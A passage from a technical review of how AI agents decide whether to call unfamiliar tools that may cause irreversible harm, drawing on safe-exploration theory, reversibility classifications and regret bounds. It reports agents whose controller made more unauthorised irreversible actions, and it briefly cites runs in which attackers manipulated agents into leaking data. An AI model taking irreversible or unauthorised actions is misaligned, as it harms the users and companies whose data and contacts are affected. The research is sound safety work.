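A bigger problem is that the agent doesn't know $p$. It may believe the chance of harm is 5 per cent when it is really 10, and then even the harmless test with $s=0.9$ is worth about −1.6. Experience corrects such errors slowly because, as *ToolGate* points out, a single run shows what happened after the agent made a call or after it skipped it, but never both. Copies help only partly. When Liu and colleagues repeated their copying procedure three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points, although they had set the models to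 be as predictable as possible.

The model also covers only one real call, but an agent may use what it learns many times. Suppose it needs the tool for ten tasks and would notice any harm after the first real call. Calling directly is then worth $95-50=45$, and a test with $\lambda=0.05$ is worth about 82.7. Even a test with $\lambda=1$ is worth about 35, which is now better than abstaining. It is still worse than a direct call, because the agent learns the same thing from a direct call while also doing the first task.

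That result should make people uneasy, because the ten gains go to the company that wants its newsletter list updated, while the loss may fall on customers who get a message they never asked for. The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who bears them, so a large enough number of future tasks can justify almost any test. Also, no one can reuse what an agent learns from a test unless the agent records it. If a hundred agents each test the same tool without recording the result, they may do the harm a hundred times.

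### Calibrate-Then-Act

An agent that could do this calculation would still need numbers to put into it. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether language models make better decisions about exploring when given explicit probabilities as well as costs. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three tasks.

In "Pandora's Box", one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. At each step, the agent can check a box or make its final choice, and every check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to choose a box once its probability of holding the prize exceeds $\gamma$, and otherwise to check the most likely box. In one example, the probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and $\gamma$ was 0.2. The agent should choose the second box immediately, for an expected reward of 0.68. With its reasoning mode turned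 off, the model checked the first box, then the second, and then chose the third, after the two checks had reduced the prize's value to 0.04.

In the second task, the model answered factual questions and could run one search, which reduced the reward. Searching is worthwhile if the chance of answering correctly afterwards, multiplied by the discount, exceeds the chance of answering correctly from memory. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was, then used past results to correct its stated confidence, because it was badly overconfident or underconfident. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029.

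In the third task, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or tabs separated the columns. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or guess and run its code. Both actions reduced the reward, by amounts that varied between tasks. A small separate model estimated the format from the file's name and was right about 67 per cent of the time.

| Task | Average reward without stated probabilities | Average reward with them |
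|---|---|---|
| Pandora's Box | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Questions with optional search | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Data files, no extra training | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Data files, after reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

In Pandora's Box, the agent followed the best policy in 94 per cent of cases when it had the probabilities and in 23 per cent when it didn't. That gap is unsurprising, since an agent that doesn't know the probabilities can follow the best policy only by luck. The result without reasoning mode is more informative. The agent then followed the policy in only 20 per cent of cases even with the probabilities, which suggests that it needed both to do well.

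The gains on the other two tasks were small, but the agents' behaviour changed in a useful way. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always tested a data file before running any code, even when the penalty for running code was small. When given explicit probabilities, it sometimes ran its code first, and it tested more when the penalty for failed code was large. The improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning was statistically significant in only two of the four settings, those where the penalty for running code was relatively small.

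Bad probabilities were worse than none. When Ding and colleagues scrambled 40 per cent of the estimates, the average reward on the data files fell to 0.251, below the 0.259 that reinforcement learning achieved with no stated probabilities. When they made the estimates confidently wrong, it fell to 0.203. An agent that is 95 per cent sure a dangerous tool is safe could do far worse, because mistakes in these tasks never scored below zero.

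That is the main limit on applying the method to unfamiliar tools. Exploration in these tasks only reduced the reward, so $\lambda$ was always 0. Checking a box or testing a file format also gave a certain answer, so $s$ was 1 and $f$ was 0. The experiments show that a small model can weigh the value of information against the reward lost by getting it when somebody supplies good numbers, but not that it can estimate how much damage a test call to `sync_contacts` would do.

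### Agents that weigh irreversible actions

Liu and colleagues address the problem more directly. They used the results from their copied environments to train a controller, a small model that chooses which kind of move an agent makes next. The agent can ask the user, look something up without changing anything, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. The controller scores each move by its predicted chance of success, minus a penalty for the interaction, minus the predicted risk of an irreversible action without the required authorisation.

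On ToolSandbox, the controller scored 0.14 points higher than a decision rule adapted from Calibrate-Then-Act. The adapted rule intervened at every step and made tasks longer. It was only one part of Ding and colleagues' method, so this comparison doesn't test the whole method.

The controller improved the agents' average scores, but agents using it triggered more critical errors, the category that includes unauthorised irreversible actions, in every evaluation with detailed figures. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their result as one about competence, not safety. The penalties they set may partly explain the increase in errors. By default, the controller's penalty for an unauthorised irreversible action was the same as for failing one task. In the model above, this means $L$ equals $G$, so an agent would call a tool directly whenever the chance of harm was below 50 per cent.

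The controller also asked the user in only 0.36 per cent of decisions. Almost all its other choices were harmless lookups or reversible changes, and it sometimes picked the wrong one. A lookup would have been best in 53 of the test cases that contributed to its losses, and it chose a reversible change in all of them.

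## Exploring only where the agent can return

To weigh the value of a test call, an agent needs a rough idea of how likely the tool is to be harmful, and with an unfamiliar tool it often has none. Research on safe exploration offers a simpler rule, which is to take an exploratory step only if there is a way back. People follow this rule without thinking about it. A careful skier, for example, stays out of a valley that has no lift. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice pilot of a model helicopter who repeatedly lifts it just off the ground and puts it down again, always staying low enough that it would land safely if switched off.

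The rule suits a robot with a map better than it suits an agent calling unfamiliar tools. The agent usually can't know how to undo a call until it knows what the tool does, and some effects can't be undone.

### Ergodicity and the chance of getting home

Researchers usually describe an exploring agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

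A Markov decision process is *ergodic* if, from any state, the agent can reach any other by following some policy. Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, and their guarantees depend on it. They can send the agent to the states it has visited least because it can always recover from a mistake. This assumption holds in a maze with two-way doors, but it fails in an office where a call to `sync_contacts` can email the company's lawyers, because the agent can't unsend the email.

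Full ergodicity is too much to ask of a helicopter, which always has some small chance of crashing. Moldovan and Abbeel instead allow only policies that keep a way home with at least a chosen probability $\delta$, the *safety level*. The agent starts in a home state and explores with a policy $\pi_o$. At a random time someone recalls it, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy for which

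$$E_\beta\Big[\sum_{s} \Pr(\text{recalled in } s \mid \pi_o)\,\Pr(\text{home from } s \mid \pi_r)\Big] \ge \delta$$

For each state $s$, the sum multiplies the chance that the agent is there when it is recalled by the chance that it gets home from there. The total is its overall chance of getting home. The agent doesn't know the probabilities $P$, so $E_\beta$ averages this total over the ways its world might work, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. At $\delta=0.9$, the agent must believe it has at least a 90 per cent chance of getting home after a recall.

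Moldovan and Abbeel show that we can't simply give the agent a list of safe actions, because an action can be safe once and unsafe when repeated. For example, if a tool's undo function stores only the latest change, the agent can reverse a single call, but after a second call it can no longer reverse the first.

The definition requires a single return policy that works well enough across everything the agent considers possible, because a way back can exist without the agent knowing which one it is. In one of their examples, only one of two possible routes home works, and the agent doesn't know which. Setting out is unsafe even though a return route certainly exists. Similarly, an agent might know that one of two commands repairs a bad sync and the other makes it worse, but this is little help if it can't tell them apart.

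The definition is hard to apply exactly. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so finding the best one is at least as hard. (For NP-hard problems, nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one.)

Their workable version replaces all the worlds the agent considers possible with a single average world, and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. The penalty is

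$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} E_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar{p}(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability. If the agent is certain, $\sigma$ is 0. If a move definitely works in half of the possible worlds and definitely fails in the other half, $\sigma$ is −0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the resulting estimate is never higher than the true value in the definition, so a policy that passes this stricter test is also $\delta$-safe. The algorithm first finds the best way home from every state, then the best exploration that still passes, and repeats both after every step. It sometimes rejects safe moves, since in their grid experiments the penalty was twice as large as necessary.

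The method was tested on a simulated rover, using real height data for a two-square-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. Performance was measured by how much the rover had reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its terrain map after 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in map uncertainty |
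|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety rule | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety rule learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution can therefore increase what an agent learns, at least where a mistake ends the exploration. An office agent can usually carry on exploring after a mistake, such as emailing the wrong people, so caution helps its exploration less than it helps the rover's. The best result also came at a safety level that allows up to a 30 per cent chance of not getting home, and a company would be unlikely to accept that risk for its customer records.

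The rover also started with a satellite map and could measure slopes from a distance, so it had some information about a move before making it. Moldovan and Abbeel consider such advance information critical for safety. An agent often has nothing comparable before it calls an unfamiliar tool.

### Growing a safe set from known cases

An agent without a good map might start with a few actions it knows to be safe and gradually move on to similar ones. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) makes this idea precise. Every decision $x$ has a safety value $q(x)$, unknown at first, and is safe if $q(x) \ge 0$. For a rover, the value could be the steepest angle it can manage minus the angle of the slope.

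They assume that safety changes gradually. Formally, there is a number $L$, the *Lipschitz constant*, such that the safety values of two decisions never differ by more than $L$ times the distance $d$ between them. If the agent is confident that a known decision $z$ has a safety value of at least $l(z)$, it can accept a new decision $x$ when

$$l(z) - L \cdot d(x,z) \ge 0$$

The safety margin at the known point has to be at least as large as the most that safety could drop on the way to the new one. For example, if a slope is 10 degrees below the limit and slopes change by at most 2 degrees per metre, everything within 5 metres is safe.

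A place can be safe in itself but have no safe way out. The agent must therefore be able to reach each new point and return from it through safe points only. The algorithm alternates between checking similarity and checking these paths until the safe set stops growing. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with high probability, an agent using it makes no unsafe decisions. The agent also tests only decisions that matter for its goal. On simulated Mars maps, it found a first safe path with 30 per cent of the samples needed by an earlier method that explored without regard to the goal.

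The guarantee requires a safe starting point, since without one the first step may be fatal. It also requires safety to vary smoothly, because otherwise an agent learns nothing about a decision until it makes it. Even in favourable settings, $L$ is hard to estimate. Turchetta and colleagues left it out of their experiments and relied on the confidence intervals of a statistical model that assumes smoothness in another form.

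### Similar arguments, different effects

Safety isn't smooth for tools, because a small change to a call can make it much more harmful. For example, the call `delete_records(record_id="1047", dry_run=true)` only reports what it would delete. Changing `true` to `false` makes it delete a customer's record. Also changing `1047` to an asterisk may make it delete every customer's record, because many systems read an asterisk as "all".

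Suppose the dry run has a safety value of 1, the real deletion has a value of −1,000, and calls that differ in one argument are a distance of 1 apart. $L$ then has to be at least 1,001. With an $L$ that large, the dry run proves the safety only of calls within a distance of about 0.001. There are no such calls, so the agent learns nothing about new ones. With $L=0.5$, the safe set would grow, but it would include the real deletion, so the safety guarantee would be false.

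A better measure of distance could put `dry_run=true` and `dry_run=false` far apart, but choosing it requires knowing what the arguments do, which is what the agent was trying to learn. Learning the distance from data doesn't obviously help either. ToolCompass, for example, trains a model to treat all deletions alike, even though deleting one record is very different from deleting them all.

Real tools have the same problem. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that a database query beginning with SELECT looks read-only but may call a function that changes data. They also used an AI assistant to help rate tools, and it recommended the "no effect" class for a tool called `browser_find` after missing an optional argument that names an output file.

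The agent also needs to find out how close it came to danger. A rover with a 30-degree slope limit can tell from its measurement of a 20-degree slope that it has 10 degrees to spare. But when a tool returns only "ok", the agent can't tell whether changing one argument would have caused a disaster.

For some arguments, similar values have similar effects. A refund of $1 is decent evidence about a refund of $2, so an agent could sensibly start with small amounts. But the effect may still jump at some threshold, for example if refunds above $50 automatically close the customer's account. The agent also has to know that the number is an amount of money before it can use this method.

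### What it takes to undo a tool call

Since similarity gives little assurance, the agent has to look for the way back directly. In classical planning, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, explain, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions after it restores the initial state. If $w$ is the state of the world before a call $a$, there must be actions $b_1,\ldots,b_n$ such that

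$$b_n(\cdots b_1(a(w))\cdots) = w$$

This only establishes that somebody could undo the call. Waghmare and Sufi also require a complete record of the earlier state and the authority to restore it without another person's help. Adding Moldovan and Abbeel's point about unknown routes home, a tool call is reversible *for a particular agent* if:

1. a restoring sequence exists;
2. the agent knows what it is;
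3. the agent is able and allowed to carry it out;
4. the agent has saved whatever it needs to know about the earlier state, or can look it up.

Suppose `sync_contacts` wipes the newsletter list. The agent can restore it only if it kept a copy and has permission to upload it. If the copy is in a backup that only the IT department can open, the company can restore the list but the agent can't.

An unfamiliar tool usually fails the second and fourth conditions, because an agent that doesn't know what the tool changes doesn't know what to save or reverse. The agent could save everything the tool might change. This is practical for a folder of files, and some software does it automatically, but a company's bank account can't be restored from a saved copy.

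An agent can also roll back its own memory. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish an agent's context, which is its record of the conversation and of what it has learned, from the state of the outside world. The agent can always return its context to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the world. After a test call, the agent needs to restore the world and keep the context, because the context holds the result of the test. Rolling back only the context is the worst combination, because the mailing list stays wiped and the agent no longer knows that it wiped it.

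Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Actions in the first class, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. A reversible action has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as cancelling a booking and paying a fee. An irreversible action has no practical remedy.

The name "idempotent" for the first class is confusing, because programmers normally use the word for an action that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice. Deleting a customer's record is idempotent in that sense, since deleting it again changes nothing. A developer who mixed up the two meanings might let an agent try deletions freely.

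These definitions imply that a better planner can't undo an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants. For milder mistakes, good rollback can save work. In the experiments, users changed their minds in the middle of a task. An agent that went back only to the first conflicting action scored 3.07 out of 5, close to the 3.17 of an agent that started again, and it discarded an average of 0.78 steps instead of 11.41. But the tools were simulated, and each had a label giving its reversibility class, which an unfamiliar tool lacks.

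Kang and colleagues look for the restoring sequence before allowing the call. A person first writes down which actions undo each tool's effects and how completely. Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the whole sequence $\pi$ gets the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

An exact inverse scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an effect on the outside world, such as a sent message, scores 0. The program refuses any change that scores below 0.8 or for which it finds no complete sequence of steps to undo it. It would therefore refuse a test call to a tool that changes something and has no entry yet, which is safe but means the agent learns nothing about the tool.

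On simulated customer-service tasks, the program raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area. Four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, while the stronger models often did worse. Kang and colleagues caution that these scores don't measure prevented harm, and that planning a sequence of steps to restore the earlier state doesn't prove recovery will work.

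### Undo in practice

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 real tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers into five classes.

| Class | What recovery would take | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the tool has no outside effect | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | 18 |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 |
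| R4 | No recovery is possible | 115 |

Most of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that change something, Waghmare and Sufi put 57 per cent in R4 and only 15 per cent in R1. If these figures are roughly right, an agent that makes only test calls it can undo exactly can test nearly all the tools that look things up, but few of those that change something.

However, the labels are drafts that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 agreed with the registry, 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to recover from, and 6 put it in an easier one. The two researchers don't present this as a measure of accuracy, and it shouldn't be read as one, because a co-author who sees suggested answers isn't an independent judge. Many differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who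 would have to repair it, which an agent is unlikely to learn from a tool's description.

In one test of whether recovery works in practice, an agent edited a file and then restored a saved copy. This worked whenever nobody else had edited the file in the meantime. When somebody had, restoring the copy erased that person's work in all eight cases. A method that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept a colleague's change to a different paragraph. It made no change when both had edited the same line.

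In Git, a program that stores successive versions of files, the agent could normally undo saving a version by moving back one step. But if a colleague had saved a version after the agent, the same command removed the colleague's version and kept the agent's. In a database test, the agent created a table and a later writer added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also deleted the writer's row.

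The database test would count as a perfect return to the starting state under Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, but their rover is alone on Mars. In a company, other people keep working after the agent's call, so restoring the old state destroys whatever they have done since. The agent should aim for the state that would have existed if it had never made the call. This requires separating its own changes from everyone else's, which becomes harder the longer it waits, so an agent that plans to clean up after a test call should do it immediately.

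Recovery can also depend on details that no tool description mentions. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor.

All these tests used small artificial files, databases and web pages, which Waghmare and Sufi chose to probe particular claims about recovery. Edits happened one at a time. The results show that an apparently good undo can fail, but not how often this happens in real work.

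### Messages and secrets

An agent cannot undo a message that somebody has read, because it has no tool that can make the reader forget it. Deleting the message changes only the mailbox, and restoring an earlier backup changes only the sender's files. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

A company can sometimes make leaked information useless. For example, it can replace a leaked password, although someone may already have used the old one. It can't replace a customer's medical history after a leak.

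Researchers don't agree on how to classify messages. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. That seems fair for a wrong meeting time but not for a dismissal letter sent to the wrong employee. When a tool changes data and notifies people only incidentally, Waghmare and Sufi classify it by whether somebody can restore the data. `sync_contacts` could then count as recoverable because the agent can delete the "test" list, even though every contact has received an email about it. They acknowledge that clearer guidance is needed on how to tell intended messages from incidental ones.

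Reading can also disclose information. Zhai and colleagues list fetching a web page among the actions that leave the world unchanged, but a web address can leak private data, as in the *Model Spec*'s example. Waghmare and Sufi's program addresses this by tracking the session. Once the agent has read any data, the program treats a call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. The same web request may therefore be harmless at the start of a session and irreversible after the agent has read data, which is another reason a list of safe actions isn't enough.

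They tried the rule on recorded runs in which an attacker had manipulated an agent. They could identify the harmful action in 29 of these runs, and the rule would have paused all 29 for approval. A rule that pauses only before changes would have paused 18. The whole difference comes from treating web requests as possible leaks.

### Learning which mistakes to undo

An agent may be able to learn from experience which actions are reversible, so that nobody has to specify them by hand. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) recorded agents acting at random and trained a program to give higher numbers to states that tend to come later. Random actions break vases but rarely mend them, so states with more broken vases get higher numbers, and a step that raises the number is probably hard to reverse. A step that doesn't raise the number may also be hard to reverse,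 because two states can have the same number even when there is no path between them. The method also needs recordings of random behaviour, and an agent shouldn't act at random on a live system.

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) let an agent undo its mistakes in two toy games. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 points for a fall. In Taxi, it delivers a passenger and loses 10 points for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. They added two features to a standard learning algorithm. The first estimates how reversible an action is from how often the agent returns to the same state within a few steps, and penalizes actions that look irreversible. The second is a rollback. When a move turns out much worse than expected, the agent learns from it and the game puts the agent back where it was.

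With both features, falls dropped from 2.2 per game to 0.004, and the average score in CliffWalking rose from −400 to −180. Illegal moves in Taxi dropped from 110 per game to 0.07. Almost all of the improvement came from the rollback, which on its own scored −175 in CliffWalking, slightly better than the full method. The reversibility estimate on its own scored −428, worse than the ordinary algorithm.

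The drop in falls is less impressive than it looks. The reported averages add up almost exactly if the agent lost no points for moves that the game took back, neither the 1 point for a step nor the 100 for a fall. The agent may well have gone over the cliff more often than 0.004 times per game, with the game undoing some falls before they counted.

In the earlier calculation, the rollback sets the harm share of a test call to zero, and the agent keeps what it learned. But the games assume that a rollback is available. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a safe way to restore the previous state, which is easy in a simulated grid and can be difficult in a real system. For `sync_contacts`, the rollback would have to cover the mailing list, the mail server and everyone who had opened the email.

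## What cannot be learned safely by trying, and the options of asking or abstaining

Several theorems describe what an agent can and can't guarantee when it has to decide whether to make a call that nobody can undo. Most are discouraging, but they depend on assumptions that often fail for real tools. An agent that can ask for help can also do much better.

### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

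In an office, the two actions might be two undocumented tools called `job_17` and `job_18`. One backs up the customer database every night, and the other erases the database and any existing backups. The agent can't safely find out which is which by trying one, because the one it tries may erase the database.

If the agent picks `job_17` with probability $q$, its chance of ruin is $1-q$ if `job_17` is the backup tool and $q$ if `job_17` is the eraser. Whatever $q$ is, one of these is at least one half, so no strategy can guarantee a chance of ruin below one half. If the agent is also allowed to do nothing, it can protect the database that way, but the company never gets its backups.

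Any guarantee of good results therefore needs a further assumption. One is that the agent can recover from every mistake, as in the ergodic environments that most exploration algorithms assume. Others are that the agent already knows enough to avoid the ruinous action, or that it can get help. Language models usually have some of the necessary knowledge, because programmers don't name tools at random. If `job_18` were called `purge_customers`, the agent would probably know not to test it. Heaven or Hell shows that an agent with no information can't have a guarantee, but an agent that knows something about an unfamiliar tool can still do better than chance.

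Researchers can also avoid the problem by lowering the standard and judging an agent only on whether it does as well as possible from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell then counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

### Agents that try everything

Even that lenient standard turns out to be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to meet it eventually. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect from time $t$ onwards in environment $\nu$, after the history $h_{<t}$. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ be the best value any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent is *strongly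 asymptotically optimal* if

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

The theorem also makes a "No Heaven" assumption, which is that the agent's value in the real environment never approaches the maximum of 1. Under that assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. The event could be the agent's own destruction, which explains the title, or an email to every customer. "Inaccessible" means roughly that, after some point, the agent has no more recognisable opportunities to cause the event with more than negligible probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself.

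The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose that in some recurring situation it tries a certain course of action five times and never again. There is a computable world that behaves exactly like the real one until a sixth try, which would bring maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that try, so it has the same experiences in both worlds. In the imagined world it keeps passing up a value of 1 and, by the No Heaven assumption, keeps getting clearly less. It is therefore not optimal in that world, which contradicts the guarantee.

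So the agent must try each course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring. If every try has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of causing the event, the chance that $N$ tries all fail to cause it is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

which approaches 0 as $N$ grows. At 1 per cent per try, it is about 37 per cent after 100 tries and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

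This is less alarming for an office agent than it sounds, because no language-model agent has a guarantee that covers every computable world, and the theorem does not apply to an agent that never runs `job_18`. Inaccessibility can even be good. If the IT department withdraws the agent's permission to run `job_18` before the agent tries it, the erasure becomes inaccessible and nobody loses anything. The theorem does rule out eventually being right about every tool by trying them all.

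One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he may have been missing something wonderful. Most people are happy to live with such doubt, and an agent that weighs probabilities can do the same. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Another action gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will never give a reward. Trying it once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for sticking with the familiar action. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent sensibly stops, even though it may be wrong about the action forever.

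### Committing or abstaining

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has nobody to ask but can always abstain. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input $x$, a list of numbers that describes its situation. It can then abstain, for a reward of exactly 0, or *commit*, which means following a policy it already has. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The agent observes a noisy reward only for the action it takes, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

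The origin, where all the numbers in $x$ are 0, stands for a completely familiar input, and committing there pays more than 0. The distance from the origin, $\|x\|$, measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing, $r(x)$, changes gradually, and a Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast, as it did for the rovers. (This isn't the loss $L$ from the earlier calculation.)

The agent's *regret* is the total reward it misses compared with making the best choice in every round:

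$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max\big(0,\, r(x_t)\big) - \text{reward of the choice made in round } t\Big)$$

Regret includes missed opportunities as well as harm. An agent learns successfully in this sense if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, because its average regret per round then goes to 0.

Liaw and Plaut first show that an agent needs to be cautious. They assume that inputs come from a distribution whose average distance from the origin is infinite. The average can be infinite even though every input is a finite distance away. For example, the distance might be 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 4 an eighth of the time, and so on. Each possibility adds one half to the average, and there are infinitely many of them. For any such distribution, the reward function $r(x)=1-L\|x\|$ gives infinite expected regret to every agent that always commits in the first round.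 Abstaining has a reward of 0, so the regret from committing on the first input is at least $L\|x\|-1$, and the average of that is infinite.

Real harms have limits, since a company can't lose more than it has, so the infinity isn't realistic. But the proof identifies a real mistake, which is committing without checking how unfamiliar the input is. Many standard algorithms make it by first trying every action once. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing doesn't help, and neither does committing with a fixed probability.

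Their other impossibility theorem shows that caution has limits too. Suppose every input is at distance $T$ from the origin, so that all of them are very unfamiliar. Then no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$. The proof is short, and it is essentially Heaven or Hell with the option of abstaining. Consider two possible reward functions:

$$r^{+}(x) = 1 \qquad\qquad r^{-}(x) = 1 - L\|x\|$$

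The functions $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ both equal 1 at the origin and change gradually enough that the agent can't exclude either. At distance $T$, committing gives a reward of 1 under $r^{+}$ and $1-LT$ under $r^{-}$, which is a large loss when $T$ is large. A fair coin toss decides which function is true.

- If the agent ever commits, there is a one-half chance that $r^{-}$ is true, and the first commitment alone costs $LT-1$. Its expected regret is at least $(LT-1)/2$.
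- If the agent never commits, there is a one-half chance that $r^{+}$ is true, and it has missed a reward of 1 in every round. Its expected regret is at least $T/2$.

Until it commits, the agent makes the same observations under both functions, so it can't base its decision on which one is the true one. Its expected regret is at least the smaller of these two amounts, and both grow in proportion to $T$. (The last line of the published proof also multiplies by the probability of committing or of never committing, whichever is smaller. That factor can be 0, but the proof works without it.) With $L=1$ and $T=100$, committing has an expected regret of at least 49.5, and abstaining throughout has an expected regret of 50.

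When the distribution of inputs stays fixed as $T$ grows, learning is possible again. Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that commits only within a trusted region around the origin, and only where its evidence doesn't show that committing is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds, and the average regret goes to 0. But the guarantee weakens very quickly as the number of dimensions increases, so it is useful mainly when a few numbers can describe the agent's situation.

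### From distant inputs to an undocumented tool

The second theorem applies to `sync_contacts` if we treat each input as an occasion on which the agent could use the tool, and committing as making the call. If the tool resembles nothing the agent has seen, every call is far from the origin. Under $r^{+}$ the tool only updates the list, and under $r^{-}$ it emails everyone in the address book. The theorem also covers calling it with `list_id="test"`, because a test call to an unfamiliar tool is just as unfamiliar as a real one.

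The theorem differs from a real agent's situation in several ways. The agent in the theorem can only commit or abstain, so it can't read the tool's code, ask a colleague or run a preview. It also can't choose its inputs, whereas a real agent chooses its arguments and may be able to find a call closer to something it knows, such as a refund of $1. The proof treats the harmful and harmless versions of the tool as equally likely, but a model that has processed a lot of documentation often has good evidence that one of them is much more likely.

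The most important assumption is probably that distance equals $T$, because it makes the possible harm grow with the number of times the agent could use the tool. Suppose instead that a good call gains 1 and a bad call loses at most 1,000. An agent with a million chances to use the tool could call it once, see what happened, and then either keep using it or stop. In the worst case it would lose 1,000 in total, or 0.001 per chance. The theorem doesn't apply to that case. So trying a tool once can be the best policy in terms of regret if the agent will have very many chances to use it, even if the single trial does serious harm. But regret, like the earlier calculation over ten tasks, doesn't account for who suffers that harm.

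Regret also penalizes caution, so an agent that always abstains may have high regret even though it has never harmed anyone. The theorem shows that such an agent can't also be guaranteed to be useful, but a company might well accept that when a tool may erase a database.

### Asking a mentor

An agent with a *mentor*, a person or system it can ask what to do, can learn about an action without taking it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this is enough. In each round the agent sees an input and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do with that input. Each action has some probability $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe, which means any irreparable harm. The agent never sees this probability. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product over all rounds,

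$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T$$

and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The product is a strict standard. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe on every call has only about a 14 per cent chance of getting through 2,000 calls.

To avoid asking every time, the agent needs a way to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$

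$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\|x-x'\|$$

The assumption is that reusing the mentor's answer from a similar situation is nearly as safe as using the right answer. If a colleague told the agent to use `mode="merge"` for one customer newsletter, the same setting is probably fine for another. Because this assumption is about similar situations, it is easier to satisfy than the assumption that similar calls have similar effects, which fails when changing one argument turns a preview into a deletion.

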